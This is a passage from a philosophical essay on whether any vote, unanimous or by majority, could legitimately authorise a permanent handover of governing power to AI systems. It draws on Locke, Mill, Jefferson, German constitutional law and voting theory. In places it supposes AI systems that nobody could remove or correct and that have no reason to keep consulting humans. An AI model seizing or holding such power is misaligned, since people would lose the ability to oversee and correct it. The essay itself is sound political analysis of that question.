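A contractarian, who thinks that rules get their authority from the agreement of the people they bind, can reply that the medical example supports the opposite conclusion, because each patient may refuse the cancer treatments that experts decide to develop. Children's exclusion is temporary and happens to everyone at the same age, whereas a handover could exclude adults for good. Against the appeal to billions of beneficiaries, a contractarian can use the philosopher John Rawls's objection to utilitarianism, that adding up gains and losses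 across people ignores that they are separate people. A benefit to someone else doesn't compensate a person for losing her say in government, and although she may have a duty to help others, that doesn't give them the right to rule her.

She replies to Shiller that creatures nobody has made can't be parties to an agreement and have no complaint if nobody makes them. But future humans don't exist yet either, and most people think their interests count. Her reply also gives her no reason to ignore digital minds that already exist.

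Besides setting consent aside, Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and a large share of resources, and AIs decide how to use the rest of the universe. He thinks most people care little about distant space, but concedes that some uses of it might horrify them. A contractarian has no objection to making this offer, since it is the kind of package that Wicksell wanted parliaments to vote on. If people care as little about distant galaxies as Bentham's Bulldog expects, and trust the AIs to keep the bargain, nearly all of them should accept it. If many refuse, he has misjudged either what they value or how much they trust the AIs, and a bare majority could impose the bargain without finding out which.

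## The case that neither stage can authorise a handover

An older line of thought in political philosophy suggests that no number of votes could authorise a handover. People who want a unanimous vote and people who would settle for a majority both assume that enough votes could.

A permanent handover would stop people from choosing rules and from making decisions under them, so it is hard to see it as a choice made within the two-stage arrangement, however many people vote for it.

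A handover differs from a group's vote to dissolve itself. When a chess club votes to dissolve, nobody thinks the vote is void because it is the club's last, but the club then makes no more decisions for its members. After a handover, people would still live under collective decisions but would no longer have a part in making them. A closer comparison is a club whose members vote to let a stranger run it forever and give up their right to resign.

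This view applies only to handovers that people cannot undo. If they could take the power back, they would still be choosing rules, and the dispute would again be about how many must agree.

### Locke on what a legislature may give away

Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* that a legislature cannot transfer the power of making laws to anyone else, because the people gave it a power "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators" (section 141). Similarly, a house-sitter may let in a plumber, but she may not give the house away, because the owner never gave her that power.

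Section 141 is more sensibly read as letting a legislature delegate power that it can recall, but not give its power away. A strict reading would make much of modern government illegitimate, since agencies write thousands of binding regulations. The United States Supreme Court accepts a version of Locke's principle but has almost never struck down a law for breaking it. If a legislature does give its power away, section 212 implies that the government has dissolved. Locke thought the people could then set up a new one, but that right would be of little use against AI systems that nobody could remove.

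Section 141 limits legislatures, not the people, who "alone can appoint the Form of the Commonwealth". By itself, it would let the people appoint an AI. But in section 135 Locke argues that nobody can transfer more power than he has, and that nobody has absolute, arbitrary power over his own life or anyone else's. If no individual has that power, even a unanimous vote of eight billion people could not give it to AI systems, though such a vote might give them a limited power to govern by published laws for the public good.

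But somebody has to enforce the limits. In section 94 Locke imagines an early society that trusts one "good and excellent Man" to rule, with no security except his uprightness and wisdom. This works until he has successors "of another Stamp", and people don't feel safe again until they give lawmaking to an assembly whose members must obey its laws. AI systems would have successors too, because their developers or the systems themselves could retrain them or replace them with later versions. People with good reason to trust the first system would still need assurance about every later one.

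Locke thought that people lack absolute power over themselves because they belong to the God who made them. This is the weak point of the argument, since someone who doesn't share that belief needs another reason why people may not give away what is theirs.

### Mill on selling oneself

John Stuart Mill offered a secular reason in chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859). He observed that a contract to sell oneself into slavery is void in most civilised countries. This was awkward for him because he thought society should leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves.

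Mill argued that society lets a person make his own choices out of respect for his liberty, and because his choosing something is evidence that it is good for him. A person who sells himself into slavery gives up every later use of that liberty, which defeats the purpose of leaving him alone. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free".

The argument against authorising a handover by vote is that people respect votes because voting lets a community govern itself, so this respect gives them no reason to honour a vote to give up self-government permanently.

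The comparison with slavery fits humanity as a whole better than it fits any one person. A slave must obey his owner in everything, whereas someone living under an AI government might keep her home, her friends and her religion, and lose only one vote among billions. Humanity as a whole would lose all its power to direct its future. But an individualist such as Buchanan would deny that humanity is a person with a liberty of its own to lose. He would have to count what each voter gives up, and for many voters that might not feel like much.

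The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected Mill's conclusion, arguing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. People make other choices they can't undo, such as donating a kidney, and some countries allow a dying patient to choose an earlier death. A follower of Mill can answer that neither choice puts a person under someone else's permanent command.

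Successionists could also quote Mill, who in the first chapter of *On Liberty* called despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aims at their improvement. He worked for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. If AI systems became as superior to people as Mill believed the British were to Indians, his exception might seem to permit their rule. Most readers now find the exception shameful, which is a reason to distrust it here too. Even Mill meant it to last only until the subjects could improve themselves through discussion.

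### A rule that abolishes itself

Supporters of a handover might avoid these arguments by using a constitution's own amendment procedure to transfer the power of amendment to AI. Legal philosophers have long disputed whether an amendment rule can authorise its own replacement.

The Danish philosopher Alf Ross set out the difficulty in "On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law" (1969). Section 88 of Denmark's constitution requires parliament to pass an amendment, then pass it again after an election. A majority of voters, making up at least 40 per cent of the electorate, must then approve it in a referendum. Suppose the Danes use section 88 to replace section 88 with a rule that AI systems may amend the constitution. The old rule allows amendment only by its own procedure, and the new rule allows it by another. Ross argued that the new rule cannot take its authority from the old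 one, because a valid argument cannot have a conclusion that contradicts its premises.

H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, had already objected that the two rules apply at different times, so they need not conflict. Ross himself thought section 88 could be amended. He proposed that Danish law rests on a deeper, unwritten rule to obey the authority described in section 88 until it names a successor, then to obey the successor until it names another, and so on.

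This solution would help successionists. If an authority may name any successor, it may name an AI, and the deeper rule would then require people to obey whatever successor the AI named next.

The American philosopher Peter Suber gives them less support. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) he argued that self-amendment is contradictory by ordinary logic but can still be lawful, because law depends on people's acceptance, not deduction. On this view the Danes' amendment would be valid if they accepted it. But acceptance has to continue, and people show it partly by not using their power to change the law. After a permanent handover they would have no such power, so nobody could tell whether they still accepted the amendment or were only resigned to it.

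Logic alone, then, doesn't rule out a handover. A country can also decide in advance that some rules are beyond amendment, as Germany did.

### The Lisbon judgment

In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, including laws that departed from the constitution. The vote met the constitution's two-thirds requirement, although the police had already arrested many of the communist members and stormtroopers were in the building. The law was due to expire after four years, but by then parliament had no opposition left, and it renewed the law.

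Germany's postwar constitution, the Basic Law, was meant to prevent a repetition. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects certain principles, among them human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Even a unanimous parliament cannot change them. Under Article 146, the Basic Law will cease to apply on the day a new constitution, freely adopted by the German people, takes effect.

The two articles rest on a distinction that the French clergyman Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès made famous in 1789. Constituent power is the people's authority to make a constitution, while parliaments, governments and courts get their powers from the constitution and so may not dispose of it.

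Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the distinction in 2009, after several citizens and members of parliament challenged the country's approval of the Lisbon Treaty, which gave the European Union more powers. The court accepted that an ordinary voter could bring such a case. In the judgment, issued with *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009), it explained that voting would lose its meaning if the elected parliament no longer had enough power to act on the result.

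The Federal Constitutional Court then distinguished two kinds of transfer. Parliament may give the European Union limited powers that are, in principle, revocable, as long as Germany stays free to leave. It may not grant blanket powers or let the Union decide its own powers. Joining a European federal state would mean irrevocably giving up Germany's sovereignty, so the court reserved that step to "the directly declared will of the German people alone".

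The treaty met this standard, but the court blocked ratification until parliament had replaced an accompanying law that gave parliament too small a role in later European decisions. The judges agreed unanimously on the result and by seven to one on the reasoning, according to the court's summary, *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009).

The judgment does not deal with AI, but one can apply its tests to a handover. Under those tests, a German parliament could give AI systems limited jobs and take them back, but could not let the systems set their own remit. The Federal Constitutional Court also listed areas where a democracy is especially sensitive to losing control, including criminal law, the use of police and military force, taxation and spending, and education. A handover of the most important decisions would cover most of that list.

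The judgment gives less support to a unanimity rule. The court reserved the decision to the people but did not require every German to agree. It described majority rule as the way a people governs itself, provided that the losers can form an opposition and may win later. The Basic Law itself never had everyone's consent. The preamble to the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* attributes it to the German people's constituent power, but the people did not vote on it directly in 1949. State parliaments ratified it, and it took effect in Bavaria even though Bavaria's parliament had voted against it.

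The judgment also doesn't establish that nobody could authorise a handover. The Federal Constitutional Court expressly left open whether the principles in article 79(3) bind even the people when they make a new constitution. If the principles don't bind them, the German people could perhaps vote to give up their own power. However, the court's example was a federal state that would have to be fully democratic, where Germans would still vote as part of a larger electorate. The court also wrote that citizens are not subject to an "inescapable political power" that they cannot freely determine, and an irreversible AI government would be such a power.

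Sieyès answered the question the court left open. He wrote that a nation can neither give up its right to will nor lose the right to change its mind when its interest requires. On his account, the people cannot give up their constituent power, however often they use it. A vote for a permanent handover would stop binding them once they changed their minds, even if they no longer had any means of reversing it.

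### If everyone really agreed

A contractarian can reply that a permanent handover would wrong nobody if all eight billion people understood it and agreed to it without threats or bribes. A philosopher who called that agreement void would be overruling everyone alive for the sake of a principle that none of them had put first.

The reply fits Buchanan and Tullock's approach well. The preface to *The Calculus of Consent* treats human beings as the only ultimate choice-makers, takes no position on which goals should guide their choices, and lists nothing that they may not agree to. One could object that a permanent handover would end the condition the preface describes, because people would no longer make the ultimate choices. But this only describes what they would be choosing and gives no reason why they may not choose it.

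The contractarian seems to be right on the day of the vote, but a difficulty arises when some people later change their minds. If one person in a thousand regretted the handover within a year, eight million people would live under a government they no longer accepted and could not change.

The contractarian can say that a promise is supposed to bind people who later regret it, as a mortgage binds a borrower who no longer likes her house. But most legal systems limit how far a person can bind her future self. An employee who breaks her contract may owe damages, but courts rarely order her to keep working, and bankruptcy releases people from debts they could never repay. Mill reported the Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time, though Mill did not fully accept it.

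Supporters of binding commitments often cite Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The sailors untied him once the ship had passed, and he was glad they had refused to do it sooner. People would never be released from a permanent handover, even if they were right to regret it.

### People who had no vote

Even if nobody ever regretted the vote, people who had never agreed to it would soon reach adulthood. Thomas Jefferson thought that this ruled out any permanent commitment. In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* of September 1789, he argued that one generation has no right to bind another, because the earth belongs to the living, who may use it during their lives but may not burden it for those who come after.

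Jefferson argued that a commitment binds only while most of the people who made it are alive. Using a French table of deaths, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and eight months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and every law expires after that time. He held that even "the whole nation itself assembled" could not validly make a debt last longer. People live longer today, so the term might now be nearly forty years, but a permanent handover would still exceed it.

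One of Jefferson's examples comes close to a handover. He imagined that earlier French kings had borrowed so much in Genoa that the interest equalled the whole rent of France. He thought the living French would plainly not have to give up their country to the Genoese, because their rights to the soil came from nature and not from their predecessors. He then imagined lenders who ask for no interest for 19 years and a very high rate forever afterwards, which would let one generation spend the money and leave later ones to pay the interest. People who accepted cures and riches from AI systems in exchange for all later power to govern would be making a similar bargain.

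He also anticipated the objection that later generations can repeal any law they dislike. He replied that repealing a law is harder than letting it expire, because factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal. Later generations could not repeal a permanent handover to AI at all.

James Madison's reply, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), has more to offer successionists. He argued that the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and that people who enjoy the improvements may owe something for them. A debt contracted to repel a conquest can fairly pass to later generations, who would also have suffered from the conquest, as long as the burden does not exceed the benefit. Someone who believes that humanity will destroy itself without AI government could describe a handover in the same way. But a debt ends when people have paid it, and a later generation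 that finds it unfair can refuse to pay. Generations born after a handover would have to rely on the AI systems to judge whether the bargain had been fair.

Like Locke and Rousseau, Madison thought that majority rule rests on an earlier unanimous agreement. He also saw that if this agreement had to be explicit, people would have to repeat it whenever someone came of age. In the society that Jefferson's table describes, 10,675 people turn 21 each year, or about 29 a day, so such an agreement would lapse within a day. Today, roughly 350,000 people worldwide reach adulthood every day.

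To avoid this result, Madison relied on tacit assent, as Locke had, and inferred it wherever nobody explicitly dissented. Silence is some evidence of assent where people can object and sometimes get their way, but very little where objecting changes nothing.

A critic could object that this argument would also rule out permanent choices that every generation makes for the next. People drive species to extinction, bury nuclear waste and decide which languages their children will speak. These choices reduce what later people can have, sometimes badly, but later people still decide together what to do with the rest. A permanent handover would take that decision away from them.

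The contractarian could require that each new adult be asked to consent, and treat the handover as authorised only while they all agree. But asking them would be pointless unless a refusal had some effect. If it did, people could still undo the handover, so it would not be permanent.

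## Whether people would agree when they already know which side they are on

Buchanan and Tullock thought that people might all agree on a lasting rule, even though they seldom all agree about anything important. Their reason was that people choosing such a rule can't tell which later votes they will win, and so have no reason to favour one side.

Economists use the term "veil of uncertainty" for this real inability to predict who will win and who will lose. Suppose that a rule would give six people in ten 20 kronor each and cost the other four 10 kronor each. If nobody knows who will be in which group, everyone expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 kronor on average, and all ten can vote for it. If they already know, the four who would lose money will vote against the same rule.

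### An imagined veil and a real one

John Rawls used a similar idea, the veil of ignorance, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their class, their talents, their generation or their own idea of a good life. A successionist behind that veil would not know that she was one. People who know nothing that distinguishes them from each other will reason alike, so their agreement is nearly guaranteed. But that agreement is hypothetical, and real voters know a great deal about themselves. Buchanan and Tullock's veil is people's real uncertainty about the future, so it could help bring about an actual unanimous vote, but only where that uncertainty exists.

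In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Buchanan and the Australian economist Geoffrey Brennan argued that people are less certain how a rule will affect them when it is general and durable, which makes agreement easier. A farmer knows how a tax on this year's barley would affect him. He knows much less about how a rule for taxing all crops over the next century would affect him and his family, because he may switch to wheat and his grandchildren may not farm.

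By this reasoning, a permanent handover should be unusually easy to agree on. It would cover almost every subject and last indefinitely, and hardly anyone can predict how AI systems would treat them. A surgeon might lose her profession and gain thirty years of healthy life. A poor farmer might become rich, or might lose his land because the systems put it to another use. This is probably the best argument for a handover that supporters could draw from Buchanan's work.

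### When everyone faces the same risk

In the example with kronor, everyone knew what the rule would do on average and was unsure only about who would benefit. With a handover, much of the uncertainty is about whether the AI systems would treat anyone well. Suppose they would leave every person either better off by 8 or worse off by 100. Anna thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of the bad result, so she expects to gain 0.98 × 8 − 0.02 × 100 = 5.84. Björn thinks the chance is 20 per cent, so he expects to lose 13.6. They vote differently even though neither has a private interest to hide.

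Ghoroghi calls a problem of this kind "deep uncertainty", in which the parties cannot agree on how likely the important futures are. He advises making it easy for people to change whatever they may need to change, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent handover.

Anna and Björn disagree about how a rule would work, and Buchanan and Tullock expected discussion to settle disputes of this kind. Discussion may settle them when people can try a rule and see the results. But AI researchers who have read the same papers still disagree widely about how dangerous very capable systems would be, and the decisive evidence might arrive only after the handover.

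A permanent rule makes people less sure where they will stand, but it also makes agreement harder, because a mistake does more harm when nobody can correct it. Brennan and Buchanan had in mind long-lasting rules that people can still amend. A cautious person who knows nothing about her future position might accept such a rule but refuse the same rule if it could never be changed.

### The six conditions

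Buchanan and Tullock also asked when someone would push for a rule that favours her own side. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* they compare Rule A, the most efficient general rule, with a partisan alternative, Rule B. A person would support Rule B only if all six of these conditions held:

1. She can predict which issues will come up.
2. She can predict how Rule A would settle at least one of them.
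3. On at least one such issue, she would do better under some other rule.
4. There is a Rule B that would give her the result she prefers.
5. Her gain on those issues is larger than what Rule B would cost her on all the others, including issues she did not foresee.
6. Everyone might agree to adopt Rule B.

They thought the first four might often hold. The fifth would require her to be almost omniscient, and the sixth rules out any arrangement that benefits one identifiable group at the expense of the rest.

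For a committed successionist, Rule A might leave decisions with human majorities, while Rule B would give them to AI systems. She can't predict most issues that will arise in the next century, but she needs to predict only one, whether humans or AI systems will direct the future. The proposal itself raises that issue, so the first condition holds. The second also holds if she expects human majorities to keep humans in charge, and the third holds because she thinks that would be a worse future. The fourth is less certain than she may assume, since AI systems with good values might decide to return power to people.

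The fifth condition depends on what a person cares about. For example, an AI developer who mainly wants to be rich would see his shares rise if his company's systems governed the world. But systems that nobody could correct might later tax the shares away, and he would have no court to complain to. He would need to know a great deal about the systems' later decisions to be confident that he would end up richer.

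A successionist who thinks that AI deserves to rule doesn't need to know what it would decide, because she cares more about who decides than about any particular decision. Similarly, someone who rejects human replacement on principle would refuse a handover even if he were certain that the AI systems would make him rich and healthy. Neither voter judges a rule by the decisions it will produce, as Buchanan and Tullock's remark about omniscience assumes people do.

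The sixth condition is not met. A successionist can't get everyone to agree to a handover while some people oppose it, and an opponent can't get everyone to agree to a permanent ban while there are successionists. In Buchanan and Tullock's account, people who see they can't get a partisan rule, one that favors their own side, settle for a general one. Here the handover is the partisan rule, so settling would mean keeping the status quo or agreeing to something much more limited.

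Even that protection depends on the unanimity that Buchanan and Tullock assumed for the final stage. If 60 per cent of the vote were enough, the successionist would have good reason to campaign for the rule that suits her.

### When one side can count on winning

Buchanan and Tullock's warning about divided societies applies when people can predict the coalitions and one side already has the upper hand. People must come to the discussion as "equals" in the sense that they accept their differences without rancour and those differences give them no obvious basis for permanent alliances.

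Economic self-interest would never lead members of a dominant group to choose rules that gave weaker groups an equal part in government. They might do so for other reasons, but Buchanan and Tullock observed that the weaker groups would seldom believe the change was for their benefit. An AI company that offered the world a generous handover should probably expect the same suspicion, even if it meant well.

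They also asked readers not to overemphasise the warning, which matters much less where people can change groups. At present, people can change sides in the argument about AI. Ten years of good results may reassure a worried voter, and an enthusiast may lose her job and change her mind. On this view, the disagreement is no worse than many others that democracies manage.

The companies that build the most capable AI systems already have an advantage, because they know more about the systems than anyone else and can decide when to release them. Opponents may have more votes, but that would make a big difference only if the companies held a referendum.

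The division could become much sharper once digital minds exist, because a human can't become an AI system the way a farmer can become a dentist, unless some technology for copying minds turns out to work. Either group might dominate. Humans who held all the power would have no selfish reason to give digital minds the vote, and AI systems far stronger than humans would have no selfish reason to keep consulting them. Buchanan and Tullock's argument from uncertainty explains neither concession. Anyone who expects either has to rely on moral motives, as Bentham's Bulldog does when he asks for proof of the AI systems' values before a handover.

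### The delegates of 1787

The convention that wrote the United States Constitution is one test of whether people at a constitutional stage ignore their own interests. The historian Charles Beard argued in 1913 that the delegates' economic interests shaped the document, but most scholars had come to reject his argument by the 1960s.

McGuire and Ohsfeldt (1986), in *An Economic Model of Voting Behaviour over Specific Issues*, returned to the question using logit models, which estimate how each characteristic changes the probability of a yes vote. They studied up to 53 delegates on each vote. The characteristics included a delegate's own property, such as slaves and public securities, and the interests of his constituents. Delegates who owned slaves, or whose constituents did, were more likely to oppose measures that favoured a national form of government. McGuire and Ohsfeldt tried more than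 20 versions of the model on each issue, and the direction of the significant effects generally stayed the same, except on the last three issues.

The data are weaker than the method because the convention recorded votes by state, so historians have to infer how each delegate voted from diaries, speeches and attendance records. A later collection, Dougherty's *Delegate Votes on 28 Motions at the United States Constitutional Convention, 1787* (2009), recovered the votes of about 60 per cent of the delegates present, or roughly 25 votes per motion at an average attendance of 42.

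Heckelman and Dougherty (2007), in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitutional Convention of 1787 Revisited*, rechecked the 16 votes on which earlier studies had relied. They dropped absent delegates and inferred the votes again from the original sources. They found that personal interests still mattered, but constituents' interests mattered less than earlier studies had claimed. They later compiled over 600 votes for *A Spatial Analysis of Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention* (2013). The law professor Josh Blackman posted an abstract that matches this study in *Analyzing the Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention* (2011). The abstract lists political experience, as well as ownership of slaves and private bank securities, among the factors that help to explain delegates' positions, so property was not the only influence.

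Sobel (2004), reviewing McGuire's *To Form a More Perfect Union*, concludes that real constitution-makers cannot satisfy Rawls's veil of ignorance. This is a bigger problem for Buchanan and Tullock, who meant their veil to describe the uncertainty real people face, than for Rawls, who offered his as a thought experiment.

However, Sobel reports that personal interests influenced particular clauses more than the Constitution's overall design. That fits the claim that people are less partisan about general rules. A delegate could easily see how a clause on slavery would affect his wealth, but he would have found it harder to tell how a Senate would. A handover to AI is more like the slavery clause, because it would specify in advance who is to rule.

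The convention also illustrates the warning about dominant groups. Some of the delegates who agreed on the rules owned slaves, and enslaved people, who numbered nearly 700,000 at the first US census in 1790, had no delegates.

### Choosing rules in a laboratory

Unlike historians, experimenters can change what people know while keeping everything else the same. In *Choosing Voting Systems behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Weber (2014) asked participants to choose a voting system for a committee in which each group, large or small, has one representative. Before they knew their group, people preferred systems that gave each group power in proportion to its size. (Weber measured power by how often a representative's vote would tip the result.) When they knew their group, they mostly picked whichever system favoured it.

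An AI developer voting on a handover would probably vote in his own interest, as would a civil servant whose job would go to an AI system. Supporters could restore some uncertainty about who would benefit by, for example, proposing a handover that begins in forty years, when most of today's executives and officials will have retired, or choosing by lot which company's systems would govern. A developer would then have less reason to vote for his own product.

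Neither device would help with people who object on principle. *Choosing an Electoral Rule* (Bol, Blais and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 252 participants in Britain and France that shows why. Each participant had a position on a scale from 0 to 20 and earned more when the winning candidate was close to it. Participants first held elections under plurality, where each person votes for one candidate, and under approval voting, where each person may approve as many as they like. They then chose a rule for two more elections, once when they knew their position and once when they didn't.

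In sessions where the two rules had produced different results, people who held egalitarian views outside the laboratory tended to choose the rule that had spread the money more evenly, and people with inegalitarian views tended to choose the other, whether or not they knew their position. Bol and colleagues had made the expected payoffs equal when positions were hidden, so following one's values cost nothing then, and the sums were small anyway. Still, participants' values continued to influence their choices when they didn't know which rule would benefit them, and there is no reason to think that voters on a handover to AI would be different.

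Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt (2013), in *Strategic Choices for Redistribution and the Veil of Ignorance*, also found disagreement behind the veil. They varied how much people knew when choosing a rule for sharing income, and different rules coexisted at every level of uncertainty. In *Veilonomics* (2015), a survey of theory, experiments and other evidence, Voigt judged the central claims about veils unsatisfactory.

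Even people who agree behind a veil may choose a poor rule. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, participants chose how many votes a project would need before they learned whether they would gain or lose from it. On average, they adjusted the number in the right direction when a few people stood to lose a lot. But an earlier version of the study, *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, reports that participants, who decided in groups of five, stayed too close to balanced rules and protected minorities too little. Suppose a project gives four people 2 each and costs the fifth 10. A simple majority approves it although the group loses 2 overall. If voters make the same mistake about a handover, they will set the threshold too low to protect the people with the most to lose, even when any voter might turn out to be one of those people.

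### What polls can show

Pollsters seldom ask about a handover directly. The closest recent evidence is a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. A person could also want to build superhuman AI without wanting it to govern.

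An older poll about government found more support. In 2021 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Madrid asked people in eleven countries about giving some of their parliament's seats to an algorithm. About 51 per cent of Europeans were in favour, including roughly two thirds of Spaniards, but 69 per cent of British respondents were opposed. The poll came before ChatGPT, and the answers may reflect people's opinion of politicians more than their trust in algorithms. A later parliament could also reverse a decision to give up a few seats.

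Together, the polls suggest that many people would let AI make some public decisions, but far fewer want to hurry towards systems they can't control. The polls don't show how many people would veto a handover whatever its terms. The 64 per cent in the American poll includes people who want proof of safety first, and evidence might eventually persuade them. It also includes people who answered "never", who would probably vote the same way even if they were uncertain about their own future.

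## Whether a veto for everyone is fair and workable

Some people would probably refuse a handover on any terms, and under a unanimity rule any one of them could block it for everyone else. Supporters of a handover can object that this is unfair to the billions who might want one, and that a group with eight billion vetoes would never agree to anything, however good.

### Treating both options alike

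The American mathematician Kenneth May gave majority rule its best-known defence in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). He listed four conditions that one might want a voting rule to meet when a group chooses between two options. The rule should give a result for every possible set of votes. It should be anonymous, meaning that it makes no difference who cast which ballot, and neutral, meaning that swapping the options swaps the result. It should also be positively responsive, meaning that if the options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option wins. May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

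*May's Theorem*, a set of lecture slides, shows part of the reasoning with seven voters. Three vote for A, three vote for K and one abstains. Suppose the rule picks A. If the six who voted switch sides, neutrality requires K to win, because the options have traded places. But anonymity requires A to win again, because each option still has three votes, just from different people. The rule can satisfy both conditions only by declaring a tie. If the seventh person now votes for A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner, with a bare majority.

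A unanimity rule is anonymous, since anyone's refusal counts as much as anyone else's, but it isn't neutral between change and the status quo. Neither is any other rule that requires more than a simple majority. Michael Munger and Georg Vanberg (2021) show this in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* with five voters and a two-thirds rule. If three voters want a change, they fall short of two thirds and the status quo stays. If everyone switches sides, only two want the change, and the status quo stays again.

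Giving everyone a veto favours the status quo, which is unfair only if the two options deserve equal treatment. Sometimes they don't. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, and few people complain that requiring a unanimous jury is unfair to the prosecution. A handover to AI that nobody could undo may deserve similar suspicion. But anyone who wants to favour one option should say by how much, and a veto for everyone favours the status quo as much as any voting rule can.

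### When a wrong yes is worse than a wrong no

A vote goes against a person when a proposal she opposes passes (wrongful action) or one she supports fails (wrongful inaction). According to Baharad and Nitzan, Rae (1969) defended majority rule on the grounds that it makes these errors least likely, given certain assumptions about symmetry. Taylor (1969) formally proved this in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

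Suppose five people vote on a proposal, and each is equally likely to be for or against it, independently of the others. The table shows how often each error affects any one of them. The last three columns add the errors, counting wrongful action one, three or five times as heavily as wrongful inaction.

| Votes needed | Wrongful action | Wrongful inaction | Total if equally bad | Total if three times as bad | Total if five times as bad |
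|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 15.6% | 15.6% | 31.3 | 62.5 | 93.8 |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 34.4% | 37.5 | 43.8 | 50.0 |
| 5 of 5 | 0% | 46.9% | 46.9 | 46.9 | 46.9 |

If passing an action a voter opposes is as bad for her as blocking one she wants, majority rule gives her the fewest errors in total. Unanimity protects her from every action she opposes, but in almost half of all votes somebody else blocks something she wants. She would accept that only if passing an action she opposes were much worse for her than blocking one she wants.

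Rae and Taylor's result applies only when the errors are equally bad. The following extension is not theirs, but the idea behind it is familiar. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* calls it well established that a voting threshold should reflect how strongly people feel.

Let wrongful action be *w* times as bad as wrongful inaction, and let a person be equally likely to turn out to be any of the *n* members of a group. She is thinking of raising the number of votes required from *k* to *k* + 1. This matters only for proposals with exactly *k* supporters, which would have passed and will now fail. The change spares *n* − *k* opponents a wrongful action and costs *k* supporters a wrongful inaction. It is therefore an improvement if

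*w*(*n* − *k*) > *k*, which is the same as *k*/*n* < *w*/(1 + *w*).

She should keep raising the threshold as long as the supporting share is below *w*/(1 + *w*). This cutoff is 50 per cent when *w* is 1, 75 per cent when it is 3, and 90 per cent when it is 9. Wicksell's range of three quarters to nine tenths therefore corresponds to treating an unwanted decision as three to nine times as bad as a missed one. The cutoff doesn't depend on how often proposals of each kind come up.

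Requiring all *n* votes instead of *n* − 1 is worthwhile only if *w* is greater than *n* − 1. On a jury of twelve, Blackstone's ratio of ten would justify requiring eleven votes but not quite all twelve, though the comparison is loose because jurors judge facts and don't vote on their own interests. Among eight billion people, unanimity would be worthwhile only if the handover were about eight billion times as bad for a lone opponent as missing it would be for each supporter.

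Even very cautious opponents may not reach that figure. Suppose, as before, that a handover carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, that its supporters would accept up to 2 per cent, and that its opponents would accept no more than one in a million. A supporter must think that losing everything is 49 times as bad as the benefits are good, since 0.98 × 1 = 0.02 × 49. If the benefits count as 1, she expects a net gain of 0.99 − 0.49 = 0.5 at a risk of 1 per cent. An opponent thinks the loss is 999,999 times as bad as the benefits are good, so he expects a net loss of about 9,999. If both value the benefits equally, *w* is about 20,000 and the best threshold is 99.995 per cent. At that threshold, no single person could block the handover, but about 400,000 people together could.

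This supports a threshold far above any that parliaments use but still gives nobody a veto, which is awkward for a defender of unanimity. She could reply that nothing can compensate for losing self-government, so *w* is infinite. But a supporter of AI rule who believes humanity will die out without it could call wrongful inaction infinitely bad too, and the formula would then give no answer.

*On the Optimal Majority Rule* reaches a compatible result with a different model, in which a committee considers random proposals until enough members approve one. A low threshold lets poor proposals pass, while unanimity in a large committee causes too much delay. The best threshold equals the chance that a given member gets more than the average benefit from a proposal. If proposals typically give 90 people 1 each and take 9 from each of the other ten, the average benefit is zero and 90 per cent of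 people get more than that. The best threshold is therefore 90 per cent, the same as when *w* is 9.

The exact threshold depends on who votes. When voting takes effort, people with more at stake are more likely to vote, so a count of ballots already gives their preferences extra weight. In the model in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, a two-thirds rule gives opponents' preferences four times the weight of supporters', rather than twice. On those assumptions, someone who sets *w* at 4 should ask for a two-thirds majority instead of 80 per cent.

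The other complication is that people's opinions are correlated. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, find that majority rule is best in many settings, but that another rule can be better for everyone when preferences are correlated. An accident involving AI might both lead more people to oppose a handover and make each opponent more afraid. Then *w* would not be constant, and no single threshold would be right both before and after the accident.

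Buchanan and Tullock's cost curves can also lead to a threshold of about 90 per cent, but only because bargaining takes time and effort. If it took none, a unanimity rule would not block any worthwhile proposal. Rae's voters can't bargain, so a proposal passes or fails as it stands, and its supporters lose if it fails, even if voting takes no time.

In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg (2013) respond to the economist Guttman, who had objected that unanimity would block a project with large benefits for a majority and a small cost to a minority. They answer that such a project produces enough to compensate the minority, so some version of it could in principle pass unanimously. This answer is sound for people who would accept compensation for a handover. Rae's model better describes those who wouldn't accept any, and the case for giving each of them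 a veto is weaker.

### What a veto protects

In *Political Argument* (1965), the British philosopher Brian Barry described five strangers who disagree about whether to allow smoking in their train compartment, which isn't labelled as smoking or non-smoking. A unanimity rule can't settle the question until they know what happens if they fail to agree. A single smoker can block a ban if smoking is allowed by default, and a single objector can block smoking if it is banned by default.

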